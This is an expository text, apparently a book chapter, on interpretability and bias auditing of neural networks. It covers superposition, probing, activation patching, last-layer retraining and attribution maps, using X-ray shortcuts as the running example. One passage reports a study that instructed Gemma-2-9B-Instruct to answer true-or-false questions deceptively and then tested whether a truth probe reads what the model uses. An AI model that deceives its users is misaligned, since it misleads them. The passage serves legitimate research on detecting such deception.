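A linear model that predicts flu from vaccination alone gives vaccination a weight of +3 percentage points. Adding age changes the weight to −3 points. Both weights describe the data correctly, but someone who read only the first would wrongly conclude that the vaccine caused flu.

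Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a single best solution, at least when no input duplicates another. They have no comparable guarantee for modern neural networks. Even a completely public training procedure may not reveal what a network learned from it. Barez, Wu and colleagues draw this distinction between how models learn and what they learn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

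### Why one neuron responds to several things

If each neuron stood for one feature, an auditor could inspect the neurons one at a time. But little in training favors this arrangement. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent two features. It could add (1, 0) to the representation when the first feature is present and (0, 1) when the second is. It could also add (0.71, 0.71) for one and (0.71, −0.71) for the other, in which case both neurons respond to both features. The next layer can recover the features equally well either way, because it computes weighted sums and its weights can be set to match any direction.

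In a distributed code, each feature is a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron is part of many patterns. As Barez and colleagues recount, Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that networks can learn such codes by themselves.

Networks can also store more features than they have neurons, which engineers call superposition. Take three features of an X-ray: a hospital's mark, a pacemaker and a broken rib. Two numbers can't give each feature a direction at right angles to the others, but they can place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

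$$\text{mark} = (0.87,\, 0.5), \qquad \text{pacemaker} = (-0.87,\, 0.5), \qquad \text{rib} = (0,\, -1)$$

The overlap between two directions is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. For the mark and the pacemaker, it is −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, and the other two pairs also give −0.5. The next layer reads a feature from a representation by computing the representation's overlap with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero.

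| Features present | Representation | Reading for mark | Reading for pacemaker | Reading for rib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 | −0.5, so 0 | −0.5, so 0 |
| Mark and pacemaker | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, so 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network reproduces a feature perfectly when it appears alone. When two appear together, it reproduces each at half strength, and all three together cancel out. If each feature appears independently in 5% of images, two or more appear together in only 0.7% of them. A network that gave two features a neuron each and ignored the third would miss the third in 5% of images. Superposition therefore often lowers the loss when features are rare.

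The second neuron in this example has a value of 0.5 both for an image with a hospital's mark and for one with a pacemaker. The two features are related only in how the network encodes them. Someone who looked up the images that activate this neuron would find a mixture of both, and could easily name the neuron after whichever feature was more common. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons and an unknown number of features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes standard transformers as also having more learned directions than dimensions.

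### An easy feature and a hard one

Auditors could try to address this by focusing on the most prominent patterns. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether the most prominent features matter most to the output.

They trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 bits, each 0 or 1. It had two separate outputs with a fixed target for each. The easy target was simply one of the bits, $A$. The hard one was the parity of four other bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

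$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The remaining bits were noise. Parity is hard because knowing three or fewer of the four bits doesn't help predict the answer. By the end of training, the network got both outputs right on every held-out example. The two features were statistically independent and each determined one output, so they were equally important to what the network did.

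The researchers then measured how much of the last hidden representation each feature accounted for. Let $\phi(x)$ be the representation of input $x$, measured from the average over all inputs. Let $\hat\phi_f(x)$ be the best linear prediction of that representation from the value of feature $f$ alone. The share of variance that the feature explains is

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|\hat\phi_f(x) - \phi(x)\|^2}{\text{average of } \|\phi(x)\|^2}$$

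The score is 1 if the feature determines the whole representation and 0 if the feature does not help predict it. The prediction was fitted on one set of examples and the score was calculated on another.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in this experiment the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard one.

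A network can be equally accurate on an easy feature and a hard one even when the easy one explains most of the variance in its activations. Suppose the easy feature sets one neuron to −3 or 3, and the hard feature sets another to −1 or 1, with each value equally likely. The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90% of the total and the hard one 10%. Each feature can still be recovered perfectly from the sign of its neuron, and the last layer can make the two outputs equally strong by giving the second neuron a weight three times as large.

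The imbalance affects principal component analysis, a common way of looking at representations. This method finds the direction along which the representations vary most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. Researchers often plot the first two. In this network, the plot showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no trace of the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two components, the network got the easy output right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components for the hard output. Training on additional easy features pushed the hard feature into later components.

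### What makes a feature prominent

Part of the difference came from the order of learning. Even before training, a linear classifier could decode the easy feature from this layer with at least 98% accuracy, which gave that feature a head start. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Training on the easy feature first made almost no difference, because the network already learns it first. Networks with equally good test results could therefore have different representations only because they were trained in a different order.

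The rest of the gap arose because networks can compute parity through different intermediate steps, as the adding and subtracting networks did for exclusive-or. These steps take up variance that a search for parity alone misses, so the researchers measured how much variance all 16 combinations of the four bits explained together. A large gap remained for networks trained on both features at once, but it disappeared for networks trained on the hard feature first.

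Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen et al. suggest that the network learns common features earlier. Some of the difference comes from the variance of the features themselves, which is $p(1-p)$ for a feature present in a share $p$ of examples, or 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%. A hospital's mark that appears on a few X-rays would therefore be easy to overlook, even if it determined the diagnosis whenever it appeared.

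Networks don't always prefer easy features. In a test with pictures of objects, two types of image network both learned color first, but one represented color most strongly, while the other, ResNets, represented shape most strongly. With some settings of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training, the preference for the easy bit over parity reversed slightly. In transformers, features that the network had to report earlier in its output usually took up more variance. An auditor therefore can't correct for the distortion with a fixed rule.

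An intervention confirmed that the network used the inconspicuous signal to produce its answers. The researchers calculated the difference between the average representations with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This could flip the network's answer about either feature for every test example without changing its answers about the other. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change because its signal was smaller.

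How much variance a feature explains is therefore a poor measure of its importance to the output, but it can still affect what later networks learn. When the researchers trained new classifiers on these representations to predict a target that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature if both were highly predictive. A feature with no special importance in one network can thus become a shortcut in another built on top of it.

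The 2025 paper adds evidence from individual neurons. Most neurons responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature usually carried more about the easy one. Comparisons between networks were also misleading, because networks trained only on hard features could look more similar to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs than to others trained on the same task.

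### Can inspection rule out bias?

These results support an argument that no inspection of a network's internals can certify that it is free of bias:

1. To recognize a bias from the inside, an auditor has to match something in the network to a factor that people can name, such as a hospital or an ethnic group.
2. Training on fixed targets does not force the network to contain anything that matches a nameable factor.
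3. The auditor may not know which factor to look for.

If all of this is true, an auditor who finds nothing can't conclude that there is nothing to find.

An engineer can sometimes avoid naming a hidden factor by limiting what the network receives. If the edges are cropped off every X-ray, a mark in the corner can't affect the diagnosis, and the engineer knows this without interpreting any neurons. But cropping removes only one source of information about the factor. In the pneumonia study, most regions of a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital system, so cropping the corner would have left many other clues. To show that the hospital has no influence, an auditor would still have to test for it specifically.

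Networks can fit the same targets with different internal codes, as the two exclusive-or networks do. Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data, as an extreme example. Each step of the calculation turns one scrambled list of numbers into another, and decrypting the last list gives the correct result. A system can therefore compute with features that nobody can read from its internal states without the key.

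The argument requires only that readability is not guaranteed, so it holds even if real networks seldom look like this. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the need for efficient computation may push learned systems toward simpler codes. Inspection also often finds readable features. Barez and colleagues describe image networks whose early layers detected edges, and text networks with neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, although nobody had trained for any of these. But finding one readable feature in a network does not show that the others are readable too.

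Not knowing which factor to look for is the easiest problem to reduce. Anti-discrimination laws name characteristics such as race and sex, and earlier failures have taught medical researchers to check for scanners, markers and tubes. An auditor can work through a list of such factors, but it will include only those people have already thought of. Before Gichoya's study, few radiologists would have listed race as something an X-ray could reveal. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses "deep opacity" for a related problem, in which the information a dataset contains depends on methods and additional data that may not exist yet.

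Even a search for one named factor can miss part of its influence. Researchers could account for the hidden steps in the parity network because they could list all 16 input patterns, but nobody can list every way to represent a patient's ethnicity. Interventions help confirm what an auditor has found, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same tools that favor prominent features. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contributions of others, making one of several mechanisms look like the only one.

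The argument therefore rules out certifying that a network has no bias of any kind. It does not undermine positive findings, since an auditor who finds a shortcut and shows that changing it changes the output has found a real bias. A claim such as "this network makes little use of the scanner model" is between these two cases, and its strength depends on how thoroughly the auditor searched.

### Models that are interpretable by design

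The argument applies to networks that engineers train for accuracy alone and inspect afterward. Engineers could instead require the model to be readable from the start. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019).

Rudin mainly objects to relying on a separate explanation of an opaque model. If the explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. Otherwise it is wrong about some cases, and users may not know which. She also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or income. In her example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offenses predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial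 score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Her general reason for expecting such results is that a large Rashomon set may well include a simple model.

Three years earlier, Lipton had already questioned whether model types such as linear models and rule lists are interpretable in themselves. Because of his point about size, Rudin's proposal applies only to models that are small enough to read. Auditors also have to interpret what they read. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively, but using the model to decide who needs treatment would have been dangerous. A doctor could spot the problem in a readable model, but someone who knew less about asthma might accept it. Similarly, an auditor can't tell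 from the rule alone whether a postcode is standing in for ethnicity.

Images are harder because individual pixels are not meaningful. For images, Rudin favors networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and show the user which examples matched. But the network makes this comparison in a learned representation, which can respond to traces left by the camera that a user would not notice in the matching pictures.

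### An interpretable language model

Madsen and colleagues tried to build readability into Steerling-8B, a large language model with about 8 billion parameters. They work at Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the approach works. They first built a system that labeled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 named concepts, such as "state elections" or "Mediterranean cuisine". During training, the model had to predict these labels as well as the missing words in the text.

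Just before the last layer, the model rewrites its representation as a sum. Each named concept $i$ has a direction $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$. Unnamed concepts, which the model learns for itself, have directions $U_j$ and activations $u_j$, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. If $W_y$ is the list of last-layer weights for the word $y$, the score for that word is exactly

$$z_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

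A user can therefore read off how much each concept added to a word's score. Each concept's direction is part of this network's calculation, so researchers don't have to estimate it after training, as they would in a standard network. The directions must still overlap because there are far more concepts than numbers in the representation, but each named concept's direction is labelled.

The reported loss in performance is modest. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The models also differed in their data and design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of interpretability. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same data. They report that adding the layer caused a small, fixed change in how performance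 improved with computing power, not a growing loss.

Those results are less informative about large models. The concept list stayed the same size throughout, so it took up most of the smallest models and probably made them worse. The models with concepts therefore seemed to improve faster as they grew. The fitted curves imply that they would eventually overtake the ordinary models, but the uncertainty is large. For models that predict the next word, the estimated lowest possible loss was 1.19 with concepts and 1.86 without, and the 90% intervals overlap slightly.

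The team tried removing the unexplained remainder $\varepsilon$, but performance fell so much that they kept it. They also tested whether increasing a concept's activation made the model write about it. After the main stage of training, this introduced 72 randomly chosen concepts more strongly than asking for them in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but the text was much worse (0.97 against 1.59 for quality). They included such changes in a later stage of training.

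By the team's measure, concepts account for 87.6% of Steerling-8B's word scores, but this includes unnamed concepts, so the figure also doesn't show how much of the model is readable. For example, if named concepts contributed 2 units to a score, unnamed concepts 5 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 7/8, or 87.5%, even though named concepts contributed only a quarter of the score.

Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. The layers that compute the concept activations are an ordinary transformer, so a concept could become active because of a shortcut earlier in the network. A concept can also encode information beyond its label, which researchers call concept leakage. Their example is a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The formula would correctly calculate the concept's effect on each word, but a user who relied on the label would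 attribute the effect of gender to sports.

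## Probing: information a network holds and information it uses

If an auditor suspects that a "sports" concept also encodes gender, she can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about gender, but the network may not use it.

### How a probing study works

A linear probe for a yes-or-no feature has one weight for each number in the representation. If $h$ is the representation, $w$ the list of weights and $c$ a constant, the probe computes

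$$P(\text{feature present}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}$$

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the third layer of a pneumonia network holds a hospital's mark. She freezes the network's weights and runs a few thousand X-rays through it. She records the third layer's representation of each X-ray and labels it "mark" or "no mark". Then she trains $w$ and $c$ on most of these examples and tests the probe on the rest. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the score depends on the probe and its data as well as on the network and the data used to train it.

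Probes often find information that the network's task doesn't require. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2026) tested three models that accept both images and text. Each model was shown photographs and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a bicycle in the image?" None of the questions was about people, but linear probes on the best layer could tell whether a photograph contained a person with 93% to 94% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes could not detect this from the models' scores for "yes" and "no" alone, but they reached 90% to 92% using the scores of the few hundred most likely words. Keeping such information may be useful in a general-purpose model, since the user's next question could be about the people.

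### A feature that is present but unused

A network can hold information without using it. Suppose a network represents an X-ray as two numbers, $(a, b)$. Let $a$ be 1 if the X-ray carries the hospital's mark and −1 if it doesn't, and $b$ be 1 for a cloudy lung and −1 for a clear one. The last layer gives a disease score of $3b$, which doesn't depend on $a$.

| X-ray | Representation | Score | Score with $a$ set to 0 |
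|---|---|---|---|
| Mark, cloudy lung | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Mark, clear lung | (1, −1) | −3 | −3 |
| No mark, cloudy lung | (−1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| No mark, clear lung | (−1, −1) | −3 | −3 |

A probe with the weights (1, 0) identifies the mark every time. But deleting $a$ changes none of the scores, so the mark has no effect on the diagnosis. Training is also unlikely to erase $a$, because its weight in the last layer is zero, so no error passes back through it.

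Real networks also keep features that were useless in training. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), who trained language networks on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic feature, so the feature couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the feature from the networks' representations.

### What a probe's score has to beat

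Before asking whether the network uses a feature, an auditor has to check that the probe's score shows the network holds information about that feature. If only 5% of X-rays carry a mark, a probe that always predicts "no mark" is right 95% of the time. The auditor therefore needs to compare the probe's score with the score from always choosing the most common answer.

Another useful comparison is a probe trained on the same network with random weights. Untrained layers still pass on much of their input, as with Lampinen's easy feature. If the probe on the trained network scores no better than the one on the random network, training has not made the feature easier to read.

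The probe may also be learning the answers by itself. Suppose it has to identify parts of speech from a language model's representation of each word. It could memorize that "walk" is usually a verb without reading anything about the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task, whose labels are random. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) sets out the procedure in two steps: give each distinct word a random part of speech, then relabel the whole dataset accordingly. If "walk" draws "adverb", it is an adverb in every sentence. A probe can get these labels right only by memorizing them, so Hewitt and Liang subtract its score on them:

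$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

For example, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 94.28% on real parts of speech and 74.48% on random labels, a selectivity of 19.80 points, so most of its success could have been memorization. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as probes with hidden layers and were more selective, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

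Some researchers have criticized selectivity. By this measure, the probe in *Probing via Prompting* was the least selective of those compared, but other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether a probe learns random labels without help from the representation, since a representation that identifies the word already contains what the probe needs to look up its label. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task. The best model for such a task only memorizes, so the task doesn't represent language fairly. They proposed a different control, though Belinkov cites later work that found the two controls almost equivalent. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace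 accuracy with the length of the message needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations. This measure penalizes complicated probes because they make the message longer.

Control tasks of this kind suit single words better than whole sentences or images. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a variant that is more relevant to hospitals. Its probes had to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with average differences in AUC of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models. An auditor who suspects that a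 probe for ethnicity is detecting the hospital instead could likewise train control probes on ethnicity labels shuffled within each hospital.

### Removing a feature

Even a probe that passes all these controls only shows a correlation between the representation and the feature. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers remove the feature and see whether the output changes. If $u$ is the probe's list of weights, rescaled to length 1, they can delete that direction from a representation:

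$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

They usually repeat this with new probes until no linear probe does better than chance, because one direction seldom holds everything about a feature.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic features such as parts of speech from BERT's representations to see how its word predictions changed. They found that high probe accuracy did not mean BERT used the feature to predict words.

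Removing a probe's direction can also mislead, because the direction may include other features that are correlated with the target. In the two-number example, suppose that $a$ is a noisy reading of the mark and that marked X-rays usually show cloudy lungs. The best probe for the mark will then use both numbers, perhaps with the direction (0.8, 0.6). For an X-ray with the representation (1, 1), $u \cdot h$ is 1.4, and removing the direction leaves (−0.12, 0.16). The disease score falls from 3 to 0.48 because the removal has damaged the network's reading of the lungs, but the drop could be mistaken for evidence that the network relied on the mark. Training the probe on X-rays in which marks and cloudiness are unrelated would avoid this.

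### Transplanting activations

Activation patching replaces part of a representation with the corresponding part from another input. If $h_i$ is the part to be tested, at layer $l$, the researcher runs a source input $s$ and a target input $t$ through the network, then repeats the target run with

$$h^{\,l}_{t,i} \leftarrow h^{\,l}_{s,i}$$

If the output moves toward the one for the source, the network uses something in that part of the representation.

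Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both patching and probes on a vision transformer trained to count black shapes in simple images. A vision transformer divides an image into squares and keeps a separate representation, called a token, for each. One extra token gathers information from the whole image, and the last layer computes the answer from it. The trained network counted up to ten shapes without error.

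In one test, the source image contained shapes A and B and the target image contained only A. The researchers copied the token for shape A from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2 even though both images contained A, so A's token must have carried some information about the total. However, linear probes could read the total only weakly from such tokens.

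| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does replacing the token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Shape | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Whole image | Middle | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Whole image | Final | Yes | Yes |

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the middle layers are still moving information from the shapes to the whole-image token. By the final layers that transfer has finished, so the count in a shape's token no longer affects anything.

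They checked 20 pairs of images on a single trained network, and the patches didn't always transfer the right total. In a test with three shapes, patching one token raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The weak probe scores may also be partly due to a shortage of data, as there were only 750 training images and each token has 768 numbers. This problem doesn't affect the results for the final layers, where the probes accurately predicted the count from tokens that had no effect on the answer.

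### What a truth probe reads

A probe's direction can mix information the network uses with information it ignores. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate the two in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A linear probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

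The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, here of 16,384. If item $i$ has direction $d_i$ and activation $f_i$, the probe's reading is approximately

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

They ranked the items by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how closely an item lines up with the probe, and again by how much a small change in the item shifted the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 200 in the two rankings shared only 22 items, though chance alone would give about 2.

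Removing 16 items that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The probe-only items had a much larger effect on the probe's output. When the researchers chose the items using half of the statements and tested on the other half, the difference was smaller, with 12.2% flipped against 8.5%.

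The probe had still found something that the model used, since deleting its direction flipped 18.1% of the answers. The ranking by $w \cdot d_i$ picked the wrong items partly because it ignores how active they are. An item with an alignment of 0.9 contributes nothing to the probe when its activation is 0, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and an activation of 5 contributes 1. When Tiwari and colleagues took activations into account, 16 items were enough to flip 17.6% of the answers. In one test, 86 of 90 flips were from "True" to "False", whether or not the statement was true, so these changes did not make the model honest. The study covers only one model, one layer and one autoencoder, and the percentages may be very different elsewhere.

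### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may also hold the core feature but give it too little weight. In the two-number example, if the last layer computed $2a + b$, the mark would determine the output whenever the mark and lungs disagreed. Setting the weight on $a$ to zero would fix this without changing the earlier layers.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on a version of the Waterbirds dataset in which bird type and background always matched. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when the same birds were shown against plain gray, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on gray backgrounds. The network could recognize the birds, but its predictions on ordinary images depended heavily on the background.

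To correct such a network, Kirichenko and colleagues discard its last layer and freeze the rest. They then train a new last layer on the frozen network's representations of held-out images, with equal numbers from every group. In effect, the new layer is a linear probe for the correct answer, trained on data where the shortcut doesn't help. They repeat the training with 10 random balanced subsets and average the weights.

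| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair color) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Negation | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

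The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, as an ordinary held-out test would. These averages fell in every case, so someone who looked only at that test would have preferred the uncorrected networks.

Retraining the last layer can also test whether special training methods improve a network's features. One such method, group DRO, gives extra weight during training to whichever group has the highest loss. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used it to reach a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% on Waterbirds, against 68.8% for ordinary training. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, the group DRO network scored 90% and the ordinary one 91.1%. Group DRO had mostly improved the weighting of the features, not the features themselves. Across all six of their datasets, including chest X-rays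 in which most collapsed lungs appear with a drain, no special method beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 points after this step.

### When the core feature is missing

A retrained last layer can use only the information that the earlier layers provide. The birds may be an easy case, because the networks had already trained on ImageNet photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture below. When the digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely, and their worst-group accuracy was zero. Probes could still identify the lower picture if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but they were much less accurate if it was a photograph of a car or truck. Once the digit and label disagreed in 1% of the training images, probes could identify even the photographs nearly as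 well as a network trained on the photographs alone.

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, give a mathematical reason why the method can fail. Let $\eta_{\text{core}}$ measure the random error between the core feature and the answer, and $\eta_{\text{spu}}$ the error between the answer and the spurious feature. In their linear model, training does best when it gives the core feature a share of

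$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

With errors of 0.1 for the core feature and 0.3 for the spurious one, this share is 0.9. If the errors are swapped, it is 0.1. Suppose the earlier layers merge both features into a single number in these proportions. In the first case, the new last layer can multiply that number by 1.11 to give the core feature its full weight, which gives the spurious feature a weight of 0.11. In the second case, it must multiply by 10, which gives the spurious feature a weight of 9.

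Their proofs cover a two-layer linear network with unlimited data, but experiments on the images with two halves showed the same pattern. When the core feature was the noisier one, training made the representations worse for this purpose. Mistaken labels add to the core feature's error, so this could easily happen with X-rays labeled by a text-reading program.

The method also requires balanced groups, so someone must already have identified the spurious feature and labeled it.

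### Shortcuts across the layers

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts are located in the last layer, as the success of retraining might suggest. They divided four kinds of image network into six blocks, the last of which was the final layer. They trained some blocks on clean data, where the spurious feature didn't predict the answer, and the others on skewed data, where it nearly always did.

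In one experiment, the task was to recognize blond hair and the spurious feature was gender. Their results for a ResNet-18 imply the following error rates on clean test images:

| Earlier layers trained on | Last layer trained on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Clean data | 5.9% |
| Skewed data | Skewed data | 19.4% |
| Skewed data | Clean data | about 8.6% |
| Clean data | Skewed data | about 6.7% |

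Training either the earlier layers or the last layer on clean data prevented most of the damage, so neither was the sole cause. Across all datasets and networks with this degree of skew, a clean last layer removed 67% to 88% of the extra errors. This fits the success of last-layer retraining, but it also means that the other 12% to 33% occurred because the earlier layers had failed to learn or preserve some features.

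No single block accounted for the whole shortcut, and the blocks that contributed most varied. With a digit stamped on each image, one network picked up most of the shortcut in its second and third blocks. For gender and hair color, the fifth block contributed most in all four networks. An auditor who probes only one layer could therefore pick the wrong one.

### What a probe result allows an auditor to conclude

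The hair-color networks show why a probe can't measure reliance on a protected attribute such as gender or race. Only 1% of the CelebA images show blond men, and the original network did badly on its worst group because it used gender. Retraining the last layer nearly doubled accuracy on that group but left the representation beneath it unchanged. A probe for gender on that representation would therefore get the same score before and after retraining.

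The same applies to race in chest X-rays. Gichoya's study showed that networks can learn to recognize it, and a probe might well find it in a network trained only to diagnose disease. If the probe's score beats the controls, the auditor can conclude that a classifier of the probe's type can extract race from the probed layer. That result matters to anyone who plans to share the representations or train another network on them, but it isn't evidence that the diagnoses depend on race.

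The probe may not be detecting race directly. If a disease is more common in one group, a representation of the disease alone allows better-than-chance guesses about race, as it did about the hospital in the two-hospital example. Shuffling the race labels among patients with the same diagnosis, age and hospital would show how much of the probe's score comes from those facts. To find out whether the network uses race, the auditor would then need to intervene, for example by deleting the probe's direction and checking whether diagnoses change more than they do after deleting a random direction.

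A low probe score doesn't prove that the network lacks the information. The probe may have had too few examples, or the information may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. For example, a linear probe trained to predict the exclusive-or of two binary inputs from the inputs themselves can get at most three of the four cases right. If the auditor finds nothing after trying several kinds of probe with plenty of data, she has reasonable evidence that the layer holds little information about the feature in any easily usable form.

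Even perfectly erasing race from the last hidden layer would not rule out bias, because an earlier layer could already have used it, as with the hospital's mark. Comparing patients matched on everything else relevant, as Badgeley and colleagues did for hip fractures, could still expose the effect.

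## Explaining single predictions: does it reveal unknown factors?

A probe can find only features that someone has already named and labelled. Post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training to account for a prediction, seem to avoid this limitation. An auditor who asks why a network classified one X-ray as diseased might see a hospital's mark highlighted, even if she had never thought to look for marks.

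### Attribution maps

The simplest attribution map scores each input value $x_i$ by the gradient of a class score $S$ with respect to that value:

$$E_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

The computer works backwards through the layers, as in training, but continues to the pixels and doesn't change the weights. A large gradient at a pixel means a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of the image.

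A gradient describes only tiny changes, so it can miss a feature that has already had its full effect on the score. Integrated gradients, another method, starts from a baseline image $\bar x$, often all black, and averages the gradients on the way to the real image:

$$E_i = (x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar x + a(x - \bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da$$

These scores add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's.

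Suppose a network scores knee X-rays for disease with

$$f = 3\cdot\text{tag} + 1\cdot\text{bone}$$

where "tag" is 1 if the image carries a hospital's tag and "bone" is 1 if the bone looks damaged. Both are otherwise 0, and the baseline has neither.

| X-ray | Score | Gradient (tag, bone) | Integrated gradients (tag, bone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, damaged bone | 4 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Tag, healthy bone | 3 | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |
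| No tag, damaged bone | 1 | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| No tag, healthy bone | 0 | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |

On X-rays without a tag, integrated gradients gives the tag a score of zero. An auditor who examined only these images would conclude that the network relied on the bone, although the tag has three times the bone's effect.

The plain gradient exposes the tag here because the gradient of a weighted sum is its weights. But this method can miss the tag too if a neuron switches off. Let the score be $3\,\text{ReLU}(2\cdot\text{tag} - 1) + \text{bone}$, which gives the same four outputs. Without a tag, the neuron's sum is −1, so the neuron is off and the gradient for the tag is zero. With a tag, the gradient is 6. Integrated gradients still gives 3, since the gradient is zero for the first half of the path and 6 for the second.

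The baseline can also hide a feature that is present. With an all-black baseline, any black pixel has $x_i - \bar x_i = 0$, so a black mark gets no attribution however much the network relies on it.

### Concepts and influential training images

Instead of scoring pixels, an auditor can test a concept of her own choosing. The usual method is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. She trains a linear probe for the concept on the representations at one layer, and the probe's weights $v_c$ are the concept activation vector. The sensitivity of class $k$'s score $z_k$ to the concept is

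$$s_c = \nabla_h z_k \cdot v_c$$

where $\nabla_h z_k$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the representation $h$. The usual TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which this sensitivity is positive.

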